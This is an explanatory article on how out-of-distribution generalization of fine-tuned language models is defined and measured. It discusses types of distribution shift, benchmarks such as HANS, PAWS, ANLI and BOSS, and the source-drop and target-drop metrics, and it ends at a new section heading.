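# Out-of-distribution generalization of fine-tuned language models: how it is measured and what drives it

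## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to generalize out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a model's ability to perform well on data from a different source than its training data, or on data collected in a different way. For language models, the question usually arises after fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters and then use it on letters from other hospitals. A laboratory might fine-tune a model on solved mathematics problems and hope that it also gets better at physics. Testing whether a model generalizes in these cases requires a definition of what counts as different data, which is harder to give than it seems.

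### From pretraining to testing

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. They adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) puts the pretraining of Qwen2.5, an open model family, at 18 trillion tokens. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study.

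In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset pairs prompts with finished answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. Training makes rewarded rollouts more likely, and the reward is now usually given for a result that a program can check, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. As Hassid and colleagues note, the reward depends only on how the attempt ends, so it does not prescribe the text leading up to the result. Developers often apply SFT first and RL afterwards, and they call everything after pretraining "post-training". Post-training uses less data than current pretraining does, but it now runs to hundreds of billions of tokens, about as many as were used to pretrain GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

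Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

In in-context learning, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model continues in the same way, without any change to its weights. Chain of thought (CoT) is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a parking lot with three cars where two more arrive, and the model has to say how many there are now. With CoT, the answer restates the three cars and then the two before giving the sum, while without CoT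 it is just "5".

For decades, researchers tested models by splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how well models seemed to do on such tests in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other researchers kept finding that models with excellent scores failed on slightly different kinds of text.

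In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, use "Two dogs are running through a field" as a first sentence. "There are some animals outdoors" follows from it, "Pets are sitting" contradicts it, and a much longer sentence about puppies chasing a stick near a boy is neutral. Length is related to the label in the NLI data they describe, where 60% of the sentences that follow from their partner have seven tokens or fewer. A model can therefore beat chance partly by counting words. A random split will not expose this, because the test set has the same pattern as the training set, but testing on sentences from another source might.

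### What can differ between two datasets

A body of data can be described by p(x, y), the probability of meeting an input x paired with the right output y. In NLI, x is a pair of sentences and y is one of three labels. In the data for a chat model, x is a prompt and y is an answer. Yang and colleagues define OOD as the case where the training and test distributions differ. Taken strictly, this definition is of very little use, because researchers can observe only samples of natural text, not p(x, y) itself, and hardly any two collections of text would match exactly. In practice, researchers call data in-distribution if they come from the same source by the same procedure as the fine-tuning data, and OOD if the source or the procedure differs.

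Yang and colleagues offer a second criterion, by which a classifier counts as OOD if it performs significantly worse on the new data than on the old. This is awkward for studying generalization, because a model that performed well on unfamiliar data would no longer count as OOD. It seems better to define the shift by the data and measure performance separately. OOD detection has a different goal, which is to flag unfamiliar inputs, perhaps for a person to review, whether or not the model would have got them right.

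The joint probability splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur. The factor p(y | x) describes which output is right for a given input, so it nearly defines the task.

In covariate shift, only p(x) changes. For example, a classifier trained to sort product reviews into positive and negative might be given reviews of a product released later. The vocabulary is new, but what makes a review positive or negative is the same, so a model that has learned the right rule can still classify them. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that the vast majority dealt with this kind of shift.

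Now suppose p(y | x) changes, so that the same input has a different correct label. In an example from Hupkes and colleagues, the phrase "it doesn't run" is negative when said of software but positive when said of mascara. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and that the model needs further learning, perhaps with new labelled examples, to find out what has changed.

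Language models routinely avoid this conflict by using context in the input, which turns a change in p(y | x) into a change in p(x). If the input names the product, "it doesn't run" about mascara and "it doesn't run" about software are different inputs, so their labels no longer conflict. An instruction in the prompt does the same for a change of task. A sentence may be negative as sentiment and positive as toxicity, but "Is this toxic?" followed by the sentence is a new x. This works only when the text contains the missing fact. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses shifts in variables that a model cannot capture from the text. It argues that these shifts can undermine both the evaluation and the training of a model, and that established methods correct only for the shifts a model can observe.

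Both factors can change together, which Hupkes and colleagues call full shift. A move from software reviews to mascara reviews is arguably an example, since both the vocabulary and the meaning of some phrases change. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that changes of subject often have this side effect, but they still classify such cases as covariate shift if the task stays the same. That convention is reasonable for sorting papers, but it means that the label "covariate shift" on a real experiment is partly an assumption.

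Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" to mean that p(y | x) changes while p(x) does not, and note that others call this concept shift. In most of machine learning, "label shift" means that the mix of labels p(y) changes while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses pneumonia as an example. A classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, flags 5% of patients in January. The disease has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

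In an invented example of how the two senses differ, 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else cough. If the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the probability that a coughing patient has it rises from about 0.9% to 32%, and the share of patients who cough rises from about 10% to 14%. Both p(x) and p(y | x) have changed, so what Lipton and colleagues call label shift would be a full shift in the other scheme. "Concept shift" is therefore the safer name for a change in p(y | x) alone.

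A model can generalize out of distribution only if something stays the same between the training data and the new data. Lipton and colleagues note that nobody can correct a classifier for new, unlabeled data without some assumption about how p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels, changes.

### Out of which distribution?

A fine-tuned model is trained on at least two sets of data, so a distribution shift can occur in more than one place. Hupkes and colleagues classify studies by the locus of the shift, which is the pair of stages between which the data differ. When a model is trained in a single stage, the shift can only be between the training data and the test data. When a model is pretrained, the shift can be between the fine-tuning data and the test data, between the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, or, if there is no fine-tuning, as in in-context learning, between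 the pretraining data and the test data. Their fifth category covers studies that look at several of these shifts at once.

An invented example shows why it matters. A developer takes a base model pretrained on the web, fine-tunes it to label product reviews as positive or negative, and tests it on tweets. Relative to the fine-tuning data the tweets are plainly OOD. They are shorter, they are about politics and football and the weather, and different people labelled them. Relative to the pretraining data they may be nothing unusual, because a large sample of the web contains a great many tweets and quotations of tweets. (It may even contain these very test items with their labels, a problem known as contamination.)

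If the fine-tuned model labels 88% of the tweets correctly, it may have learned something about sentiment from the reviews that carries over, or the base model could already do this and the reviews added nothing. Running the base model on the same tweets helps distinguish these explanations. If it scores 87%, hardly anything has transferred. If it scores 60%, fine-tuning added 28 points, though part of that gain may come from learning to answer with one of the two permitted words. Hupkes and colleagues remark that this comparison is easy to make when a model is fine-tuned on one set of tasks and tested on another, but that few studies make it.

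The fine-tuning distribution is even harder to define for RL, because the prompts are fixed but the model writes the answers, which change as it trains. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training on human preferences as a moving target, because the harder the model is optimized, the more it may produce answers unlike the ones people judged when they built the reward. For RL, then, "in-distribution" makes most sense as a description of the prompts and the scoring method.

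People outside the company that trained a model often don't know what is in its pretraining data. Yang and colleagues noted in 2023 that this made OOD examples hard to define for large models. They described two workarounds, which are to test on synthetic data or on real data from after the model's collection date (2021 for ChatGPT at the time). Both give some assurance that the model has not seen the test items, but they don't make the items different in kind from the training data, since a news report from last week can read very much like one from five years ago.

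Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalization without examining how the test data relate to the training data. The share of such studies grew over the five years before their review, and they attribute this to training corpora that keep getting larger and are often closed to the public.

A cleaner solution is to control the training data from the start. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so the researchers know that the model has had practically no exposure to them. They then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words, and they can vary that share to control the amount of shift. The drawback is that this is a toy model, and the results may not hold for models trained on large amounts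 of internet text.

Fine-tuning studies can at least specify exactly how their test data differ from their fine-tuning data. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) fine-tunes a model on 3,200 decision problems in which a transition probability p, which governs how often the situation changes, lies between 0.5 and 1. It then tests the model on problems with p between 0.3 and 0.5. The model's decisions fell only 0 to 7% short of the best possible, but the paper cautions that the test problems may have been easier, despite being outside the training range, because the situation changes less often when p is low.

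A test set is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to some reference distribution. For fine-tuned models, the reference is usually the fine-tuning data, so any claim about how the test set relates to the pretraining data has to be made separately.

### How new is the test?

Even with the fine-tuning data as the agreed reference, "unseen" covers very different distances.

The case closest to the training data is new items from the same dataset. There is no distribution shift here, but a model can still fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of addition modulo a prime number, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. A model is trained on a random part of the complete addition table and tested on the remaining entries. If it has only memorized the training entries, it will get the remaining ones wrong, because filling those in requires having learned the rule.

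A larger shift is to a new dataset for the same task. The labels nominally keep their meaning, but the sentences and the method of collecting them change. For NLI, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) names HANS and ANLI, both of which were designed to make models fail. HANS was built to catch models that rely on superficial cues, and ANLI was written in rounds, each meant to fool existing models.

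A new task is the furthest shift from the training data. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tunes models on OpinionQA and Family Feud to match the spread of answers that people give. It then tests them separately on unseen samples, samples from other topics, and samples from other tasks. It measures general knowledge with MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with a single correct answer, across 57 subjects. It compares the fine-tuned model with the baseline model on the same questions, which many other studies don't do.

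The levels overlap. A new mathematics competition could count as a new dataset, or just as more items of a familiar kind. Hassid and colleagues argue that researchers used to collect a dataset and then split off a test set, but now a hard benchmark appears first, and developers gather and generate training data that resemble it until it has been "pulled in-distribution". As evidence, they trained models from random weights, with no pretraining, on about 3.2 million mathematics questions with worked answers. The makers of that dataset had already removed questions that closely resembled benchmark problems. A model with 7 billion weights still got 43% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult American school competition, whose problems were new to it but of a familiar kind. One could object that millions of worked solutions might teach a fair amount of real mathematics, which the term "distribution-fitting"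 rather plays down. Either way, a new benchmark can still closely resemble the training data.

An input can also differ from the fine-tuning data in more than one way. "Domain" usually refers loosely to a text's topic and source, but fine-tuning data have other regularities that nobody chose. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own phrasing and layout, and how models tie their behaviour to these incidental features. Some models reject true facts when the question comes in a particular format. Both the fact and the format may be familiar to the model, even though the combination is new.

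The prompt can also reduce how far the model has to generalize. If the developer in the earlier example puts ten labelled tweets before each test tweet, the model no longer has to go from reviews to tweets unaided. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* classifies this as domain adaptation, in which the model receives information about the new domain, and distinguishes it from OOD generalization.

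### New abilities and old ones

A fine-tuned model can do well on unfamiliar data because fine-tuning gave it an ability it lacked or because it kept one it already had. Researchers who fine-tune a model on mathematics would test it on physics to see whether it has improved, and on history mostly to check that it hasn't got worse. Papers report both as generalization, and an average score can hide the difference.

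If a model loses a hundred correct answers during training and gains a hundred others, its average score stays the same, even though knowing one president does not make up for forgetting another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the model's answers to each question before and after training. It counts a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as "backward transfer".

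Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards looks just like forgetting. If the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options, and its accuracy is a before training and b after, the expected share of such false losses is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Harmon and colleagues correct their measure of forgetting for lucky guesses. They multiply the share of questions the model got right by luck before training by the share it gets wrong afterwards, and subtract the result. Without this correction, a model that guessed blindly on yes-or-no questions both before and after training would appear to have forgotten a quarter of them. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, they found that training base models on reasoning with SFT or RL brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was generally low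 in those runs, but large for questions about culture.

Neither count directly measures a model's knowledge. A model that has only been pretrained often needs a carefully built prompt to produce an answer it has already learned, while a fine-tuned model responds to a plain question, so an apparent gain may be old knowledge that has become easier to access. Apparent losses can also mislead. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialized for programming that, when asked in chat format who was president of the United States, may reply and then continue into computer code, with the answer somewhere in the output.

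## How are out-of-distribution test sets chosen?

Testing a fine-tuned model on unfamiliar data requires a test set that differs from the fine-tuning data but has known correct answers. The easiest method is to take two existing datasets for the same task, fine-tune on one and test on the other. Researchers have also built test items around a weakness they suspected, or paid people to keep writing items until a model got them wrong. These methods give very different scores, and the change of data isn't always the cause of a low score.

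### Natural pairs and splits

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on SST-2, a set of short movie reviews by experts, and tested them on IMDb, which has long reviews by ordinary viewers. They also did the reverse. Where a dataset recorded what kind of text each item was, they split it by kind, dividing Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by type of product, and the sentence pairs of MNLI, a large NLI dataset, by genre.

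Many of these shifts were mild. After training on MNLI's telephone conversations, BERT (a small language model from 2018) got 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Accuracy also barely changed on the Yelp and Amazon splits. Models without pretraining could do much worse. On a test of how close two sentences are in meaning, the score of an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, fell by over 35% between two sets of captions, while the score of RoBERTa, which resembles BERT but had more pretraining data, rose slightly. The difficulty of a natural pair therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

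*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to eight tasks from GLUE. It kept GLUE's training data and added 13 test datasets from elsewhere with the same types of label. For example, a model trained on SST-2 is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian online shop Flipkart. Scores fell by a fifth on average, and the best model scored 89.2 on GLUE but 74.6 on the new sets.

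They also had people label 1,000 items from each new set after seeing a few examples from the original one. People averaged 81.3, which is higher than every model's score but low enough to suggest that some of the new items are hard or have debatable labels, whatever a model was trained on. The 13 sets in the average also differ widely, from a second portion of MNLI itself to the deliberately difficult HANS.

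### Sets built to expose a shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set based on a guess about how models get NLI questions right. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", all the words still match, so a model using the shortcut would still answer that the second sentence follows. That answer is now wrong, because the actor received the money.

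Training on MNLI rewards this shortcut because it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. Among training pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 where the second sentence follows from the first and 261 where it doesn't. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle those with a separate shortcut about negation.

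HANS has 30,000 pairs made from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer in exactly half of them. Some pairs test two narrower versions of the shortcut. In one, the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, so a model might wrongly conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. In the other, the second sentence is a complete clause within the first, so a model might wrongly conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. When a construction depended on the verb, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure.

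Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on the HANS pairs where the shortcut works. On the other pairs, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap the subject and the object. An overall score hides this pattern, since a model that always answers "follows" gets 50% on HANS.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, did something similar for paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but describe different trips. Such pairs are rare in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a standard training set of 400,000 question pairs. Only about 1,000 of its pairs have identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues made new pairs by swapping words within real sentences, discarded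 results that a language model rated as unnatural, and had five people judge each remaining pair.

BERT trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) got over 90% accuracy on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, even though both sets cover the same subject matter. Since 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, a model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about the same.

Both teams then added items of the new kind to the training data. With 12,000 PAWS pairs, BERT rose to 85% on PAWS without getting worse on QQP. With 30,000 pairs modelled on HANS, the NLI models did very well on HANS, except for one that has no access to word order. Most of the models could evidently learn the distinction but hadn't learned it from the original data. This makes HANS and PAWS fairly clean tests, because the low scores come from the difference between the training data and the test.

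### Sets written to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) built the ANLI test sets by having crowd workers look for a model's weaknesses. A worker saw a passage and a label, wrote a sentence to fit that label, and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. Two other people checked each sentence that fooled the model, a third broke ties, and only confirmed errors went into the test sets. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and started the next round.

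The first round targeted a BERT model trained on MNLI and SNLI, an older NLI dataset based on image captions. By design, that model gets 0% on the first test set. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, gets 47.6%. The second round targeted a group of RoBERTa models, and now the order reverses. The targeted RoBERTa gets 19.3%, while BERT, generally the weaker model, gets 32.6% after similar training. (Chance is 33%.)

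Nie and colleagues stress that the targeted models still scored below chance when workers faced a model picked at random from the group each time. They take this as a sign that the workers had found weaknesses shared by that whole class of model. That seems right, but it also means an ANLI score partly reflects how closely a model resembles the one the workers were trying to fool.

### The BOSS protocol

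Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that researchers had been choosing test sets by popularity, and that many of these sets were too similar to the training data or too easy. They used a fixed procedure to choose the datasets for their benchmark, BOSS, which has five tasks, each with one training set and three test sets. For sentiment analysis, for example, they started with seven candidate datasets.

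1. **Choose a large and diverse training set.** They ruled out IMDb and DSC (another set of Amazon product reviews) because these have no neutral class, so a model trained on them couldn't learn it. SST and SemEval had fewer than 10,000 training examples per class. They chose their Amazon dataset, which covers 29 categories of product, over the less varied Yelp.
2. **Look for test sets with low similarity to it.** SimCSE is a model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Yuan and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each dataset to get its centroid, and compared centroids by the cosine of the angle between them. They also allowed at most one dataset from each kind of source.
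3. **Give priority to large drops.** They fine-tuned T5-large, a model with about 740 million weights, on the Amazon reviews, tested it on every candidate and favoured the sets with the lowest scores.

If f(x) is the embedding of a text x, and dataset A has n texts, the similarity of A and B is

c_A = (1/n) · Σ f(x), summed over the texts in A

similarity(A, B) = 100 · (c_A · c_B) / (‖c_A‖ ‖c_B‖)

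The results for all seven datasets were as follows.

| Test set | Kind of text | Classes | Average length (words) | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of T5-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| IMDb | Movie reviews | 2 | 229 | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | 3 | 132 | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| SST | Movie reviews | 3 | 19 | 33.7 | 75.2 |
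| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 20 | 24.7 | 49.9 |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 3 | 14 | 57.3 | 47.4 |

Yuan and colleagues chose SST, SemEval and DynaSent as the test sets.

Low similarity to Amazon does not explain why a test set is hard, because accuracy does not consistently fall as similarity falls. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than any other set except DSC, but the model is least accurate on it. IMDb is much less similar, and the model does better on it than on Amazon itself.

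Part of IMDb's advantage is that it has two classes where Amazon has three. Neutral reviews are probably the easiest to get wrong, so the model's 92.7% on IMDb and 90.9% on Amazon aren't quite comparable. But the number of classes doesn't fully explain the pattern. Yelp and DynaSent both have three classes and a similarity of 89.0, yet the model gets 89.3% on Yelp and 47.4% on DynaSent.

The centroid is a crude measure that roughly captures the average topic of a dataset's texts. Two datasets can have similar centroids even when the opinions in one are much harder to identify. DynaSent combines difficult sentences selected from existing datasets with sentences that people wrote to fool a model, and neither method necessarily changes the topic.

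The scores correlate more closely with text length than with similarity. The three sets with low scores average 14 to 20 words per text, while the other three new sets average at least 130. A long review gives a model more chances to find a clear opinion. With only six new test sets, this could be a coincidence, and the labels may also differ in meaning. Amazon's neutral class consists of three-star reviews, which often mix praise and complaint, whereas a neutral tweet might just give a match's start time.

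Similarity is also a poor guide to performance in question answering, where BOSS uses SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the training set. Performance is scored by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. AdversarialQA has a similarity of 96.3 to SQuAD but an F1 of 51.2. SQuAD Shifts, which takes its passages from more varied sources, has a similarity of 42.8 but an F1 of 89.0.

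Yuan and colleagues kept AdversarialQA despite its similarity to SQuAD, because its writers had deliberately based it on that dataset. They made the same exception for an adversarial set of toxic comments with a similarity of 95.2 to its training set, but rejected two other toxicity datasets as too similar at 79.6 and 76.2. The size of the performance drop seems to have mattered more than the similarity.

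### Does a low score come from the shift?

One objection to prioritizing large drops is that some items are hard for any model, whatever its training data. Choosing test sets because a model fails on them therefore mixes this general difficulty with real effects of the shift.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, show how much the selection of test items can matter even when the data source stays the same. They filtered the items with a method called AFLite, which fits many simple classifiers to embeddings from one partly trained model, the adversary. AFLite then removes the items that enough of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few items are left to remove.

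Most of the models tested scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. None scored above 45% on the items that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary. These items come from the same source as the training data, so there is no distribution shift in the usual sense, but the drop is about as large as T5-large's drop from Amazon reviews to tweets.

The filtering also changed how the models ranked, and the ranking depended on the choice of adversary. Filtering lowered a model's score most when the adversary had started from the same pretrained model, and it kept a disproportionate share of items whose labels human annotators had disagreed about. Phang and colleagues add that some of the reordering may be noise. On the NLI sets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank. They saw similar signs in ANLI, but had too few datasets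 of that kind to draw a firm conclusion.

BOSS selects whole datasets rather than single items, which should weaken the effect. But several of the datasets it selects, including ANLI, AdversarialQA and DynaSent, contain items that people wrote or chose because a model got them wrong.

One way to separate the two causes is to train a model on data of the same kind as the test. Any improvement suggests that the original training data lacked something, and the remaining errors point to difficult items or doubtful labels. On PAWS, such training removed most of BERT's errors, raising its accuracy from 33% to 85%. The gain on ANLI was smaller. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 25.4% on the second round and 22.1% on the third. After Nie and colleagues added over 160,000 ANLI examples and another dataset to its training, it scored 48.9% and 44.4%. The check is imperfect, because ANLI's training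 data include easier items that didn't fool the model. Still, most of the shortfall on these two rounds remained after the added training had largely removed the distribution shift.

Another check is to test a model that wasn't fine-tuned on the training set. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo an instruction but no examples. It scored 85.6% on Amazon and 74.5% on DynaSent, a gap of 11 points, compared with 44 for T5-large. Most of T5-large's drop on DynaSent therefore doesn't seem to come from sentences that are hard for every model.

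The SemEval result is less clear. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 68.3%, and 66.8% when the prompt included examples from SemEval's own training data, so the tweets may be difficult to label. Yuan and colleagues caution that contamination may make these tests look easier for large models than they are.

### Which older sets still challenged models

Test sets also become easier as models improve. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, surveyed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected their pairs of training and test sets. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on 13 of the training sets. They judged a pair to be of little further use if at least one model scored over 90% on the training dataset's own test set and no more than 3 points lower on the paired test set.

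Fourteen pairs met this standard, including SST-2 and IMDb in both directions. The largest T5 model, trained on SST-2, scored 96.0% on SST-2 and 95.3% on IMDb. The natural pair of SQuAD and NewsQA was still hard, however. Models trained on SQuAD reached an F1 of at most 66.6 on NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles.

Gupta and colleagues then looked at the sets that researchers had designed to be hard, using only models that got at least 85% on their original test. The best scores were:

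- **ANLI:** 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on its three rounds.
- **PAWS, the Quora part:** 50.9%. If the mix of labels was the usual one, a model could get about 69% by never answering "paraphrase".
- **HANS:** 98.9% on plain word overlap, as in the example of the judge and the actor, but 70.3% on unbroken stretches and 71.2% on complete clauses.

Better training data could correct much of the weakness on HANS. Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 model on WANLI, an NLI dataset produced by GPT-3 and human workers. The model didn't do very badly on any part of HANS, although it scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test set. This fits the earlier finding that the weakness came mainly from training on MNLI.

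These results are for models from 2023. A high score from a newer model would be harder to interpret because the test sets have been public for years.

### Training on mathematics and testing on other tasks

Since 2025, studies have commonly fine-tuned a general model on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and then tested it on other tasks. A typical test for code is LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests and scores a solution by running it. GPQA tests science with difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. IFEval tests instruction following with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

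The tests no longer need to share a set of labels with the training data, which removes the problem of comparing two classes with three. But a drop in score from the training task to the test now means very little. If a model scores 80% in mathematics and 50% in science, the 30-point difference doesn't measure a loss of ability. The comparison that matters is again with the base model on the same test.

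Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning also resolves much of the objection about difficulty, because a hard question is equally hard for both versions. Researchers can therefore use a difficult benchmark without creating an apparent loss. But if it is so difficult that both versions score near chance, it can't show transfer.

The design usually doesn't measure how far each test is from the training data. A physics question may need the same algebra as the mathematics problems used for training, and a contest programming problem also calls for step-by-step reasoning towards a result that a program can check. An instruction to use at least 400 words has little in common with either. Researchers mostly choose these benchmarks because they are already standard, a habit that Yuan and colleagues criticized in 2023.

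Several things also change at once, including the subject and the length and format of the answer. A model that has learned to end every response with a number in a box might lose marks on a multiple-choice test for that reason alone. Instruction-following tests are mostly used to check whether fine-tuning has damaged that ability, since the mathematics data give the model little practice in following instructions.

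## How is generalization scored?

The simplest score is raw OOD accuracy, the share of items in a new test set that a fine-tuned model gets right. This is often all a user needs, but it doesn't show why a model scores high or low. A low score may reflect a hard test set rather than poor transfer, as with some of the sets in the previous section. A model with a higher OOD score than others may transfer better, or it may just be better overall. Other scores are meant to separate these explanations by comparing the model either with one trained on the target data or with the trend across many models.

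### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the domain a model was trained on the source and the domain it is tested on the target. They use three scores:

- SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source.
- ST is the score of that same model on the target.
- TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target.

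There are then two ways to measure a loss:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Subtracting the second line from the first removes ST, which gives

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The term SS − TT is the in-domain difference. It is positive when the target is harder even for a model trained on it, and it doesn't depend on how well a model transfers. The source drop can therefore be large only because the target is hard.

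The two measures can have opposite signs. In this invented example, a model trained on product reviews is tested on tweets and on hotel reviews.

| Target | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | SS − TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 90 | 70 | 68 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| Hotel reviews | 90 | 92 | 97 | −2 | 5 | −7 |

The model scores slightly higher on tweets than a model trained on tweets, but on hotel reviews it scores 5 points lower than a model trained on hotel reviews would. The source drop alone would suggest the opposite, that the model fails on tweets and generalizes well to hotel reviews.

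Adding PAWS or ANLI examples to the training data, as in the previous section, is an informal version of the target drop. The target drop's main drawback is that it requires labelled training data from the target, which many test sets lack. It also depends on the quality of those data. If the training tweets are carelessly labelled, TT will be low and the transferred model will look better than it should.

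### What the two drops show in practice

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of seven tasks in which every domain has enough labelled data to be either source or target. They measured over 14,000 shifts with 21 models, some fine-tuned and some given a few examples in the prompt.

DeBERTa-large, one of the larger fine-tuned models, scored an average of 2.1 points lower on new domains in sentiment analysis, 1.5 lower in NLI and 0.4 lower in question answering. The drop was much larger in aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model has to identify both the feature being judged (such as a laptop's battery) and the opinion of it. The average score there fell from 72.0 to 50.2.

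The source drop and the target drop are equal when averaged over all pairs of domains, because each domain is the source as often as it is the target, but they differ a lot for single pairs. In NLI, the in-domain difference accounted for 83% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops but only 6% in their target drops. In question generation, the figures were 96% and 2%.

The source drop varied more from pair to pair in every task. If source and target are drawn independently from the same pool of domains, SS and TT have the same variance, and

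Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 · [Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)]

So the source drop is the noisier measure whenever ST follows TT more closely than it follows SS. Calderon and colleagues found that it does. In NLI, the fine-tuned models' scores on a target correlated at 0.82 with TT and −0.28 with SS. A model's score on its own domain is a poor predictor of which new domains it will do badly on.

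In most tasks, both drops were positive for fine-tuned models in more than half of the shifts. In many other cases, the score rose on the new domain but stayed below TT, so a researcher looking only at the source drop would have seen no problem.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that studies using deliberately hard test sets and the source drop exaggerate how fragile models are. This is a fair criticism of benchmarks like BOSS, which chose its test sets partly by the size of the drop. But their own shifts are mostly changes of topic, often within one dataset, and they acknowledge that more complex shifts would be harsher.

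They also tested whether vocabulary differences between domains predict the drops. For fine-tuned sentiment models, the correlation was 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. This may help explain why similarity predicted accuracy so poorly in BOSS, where accuracy also reflected the difficulty of the target. In NLI, though, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.02.

A model whose score drops little on unfamiliar domains does not necessarily score well there. On three domains of aspect-based sentiment analysis, the best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 on familiar domains to 47.2 on unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4 with four examples in its prompt fell from 51.0 to 47.9. GPT-4 dropped far less, but the two scored about the same on unfamiliar domains.

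### Effective robustness

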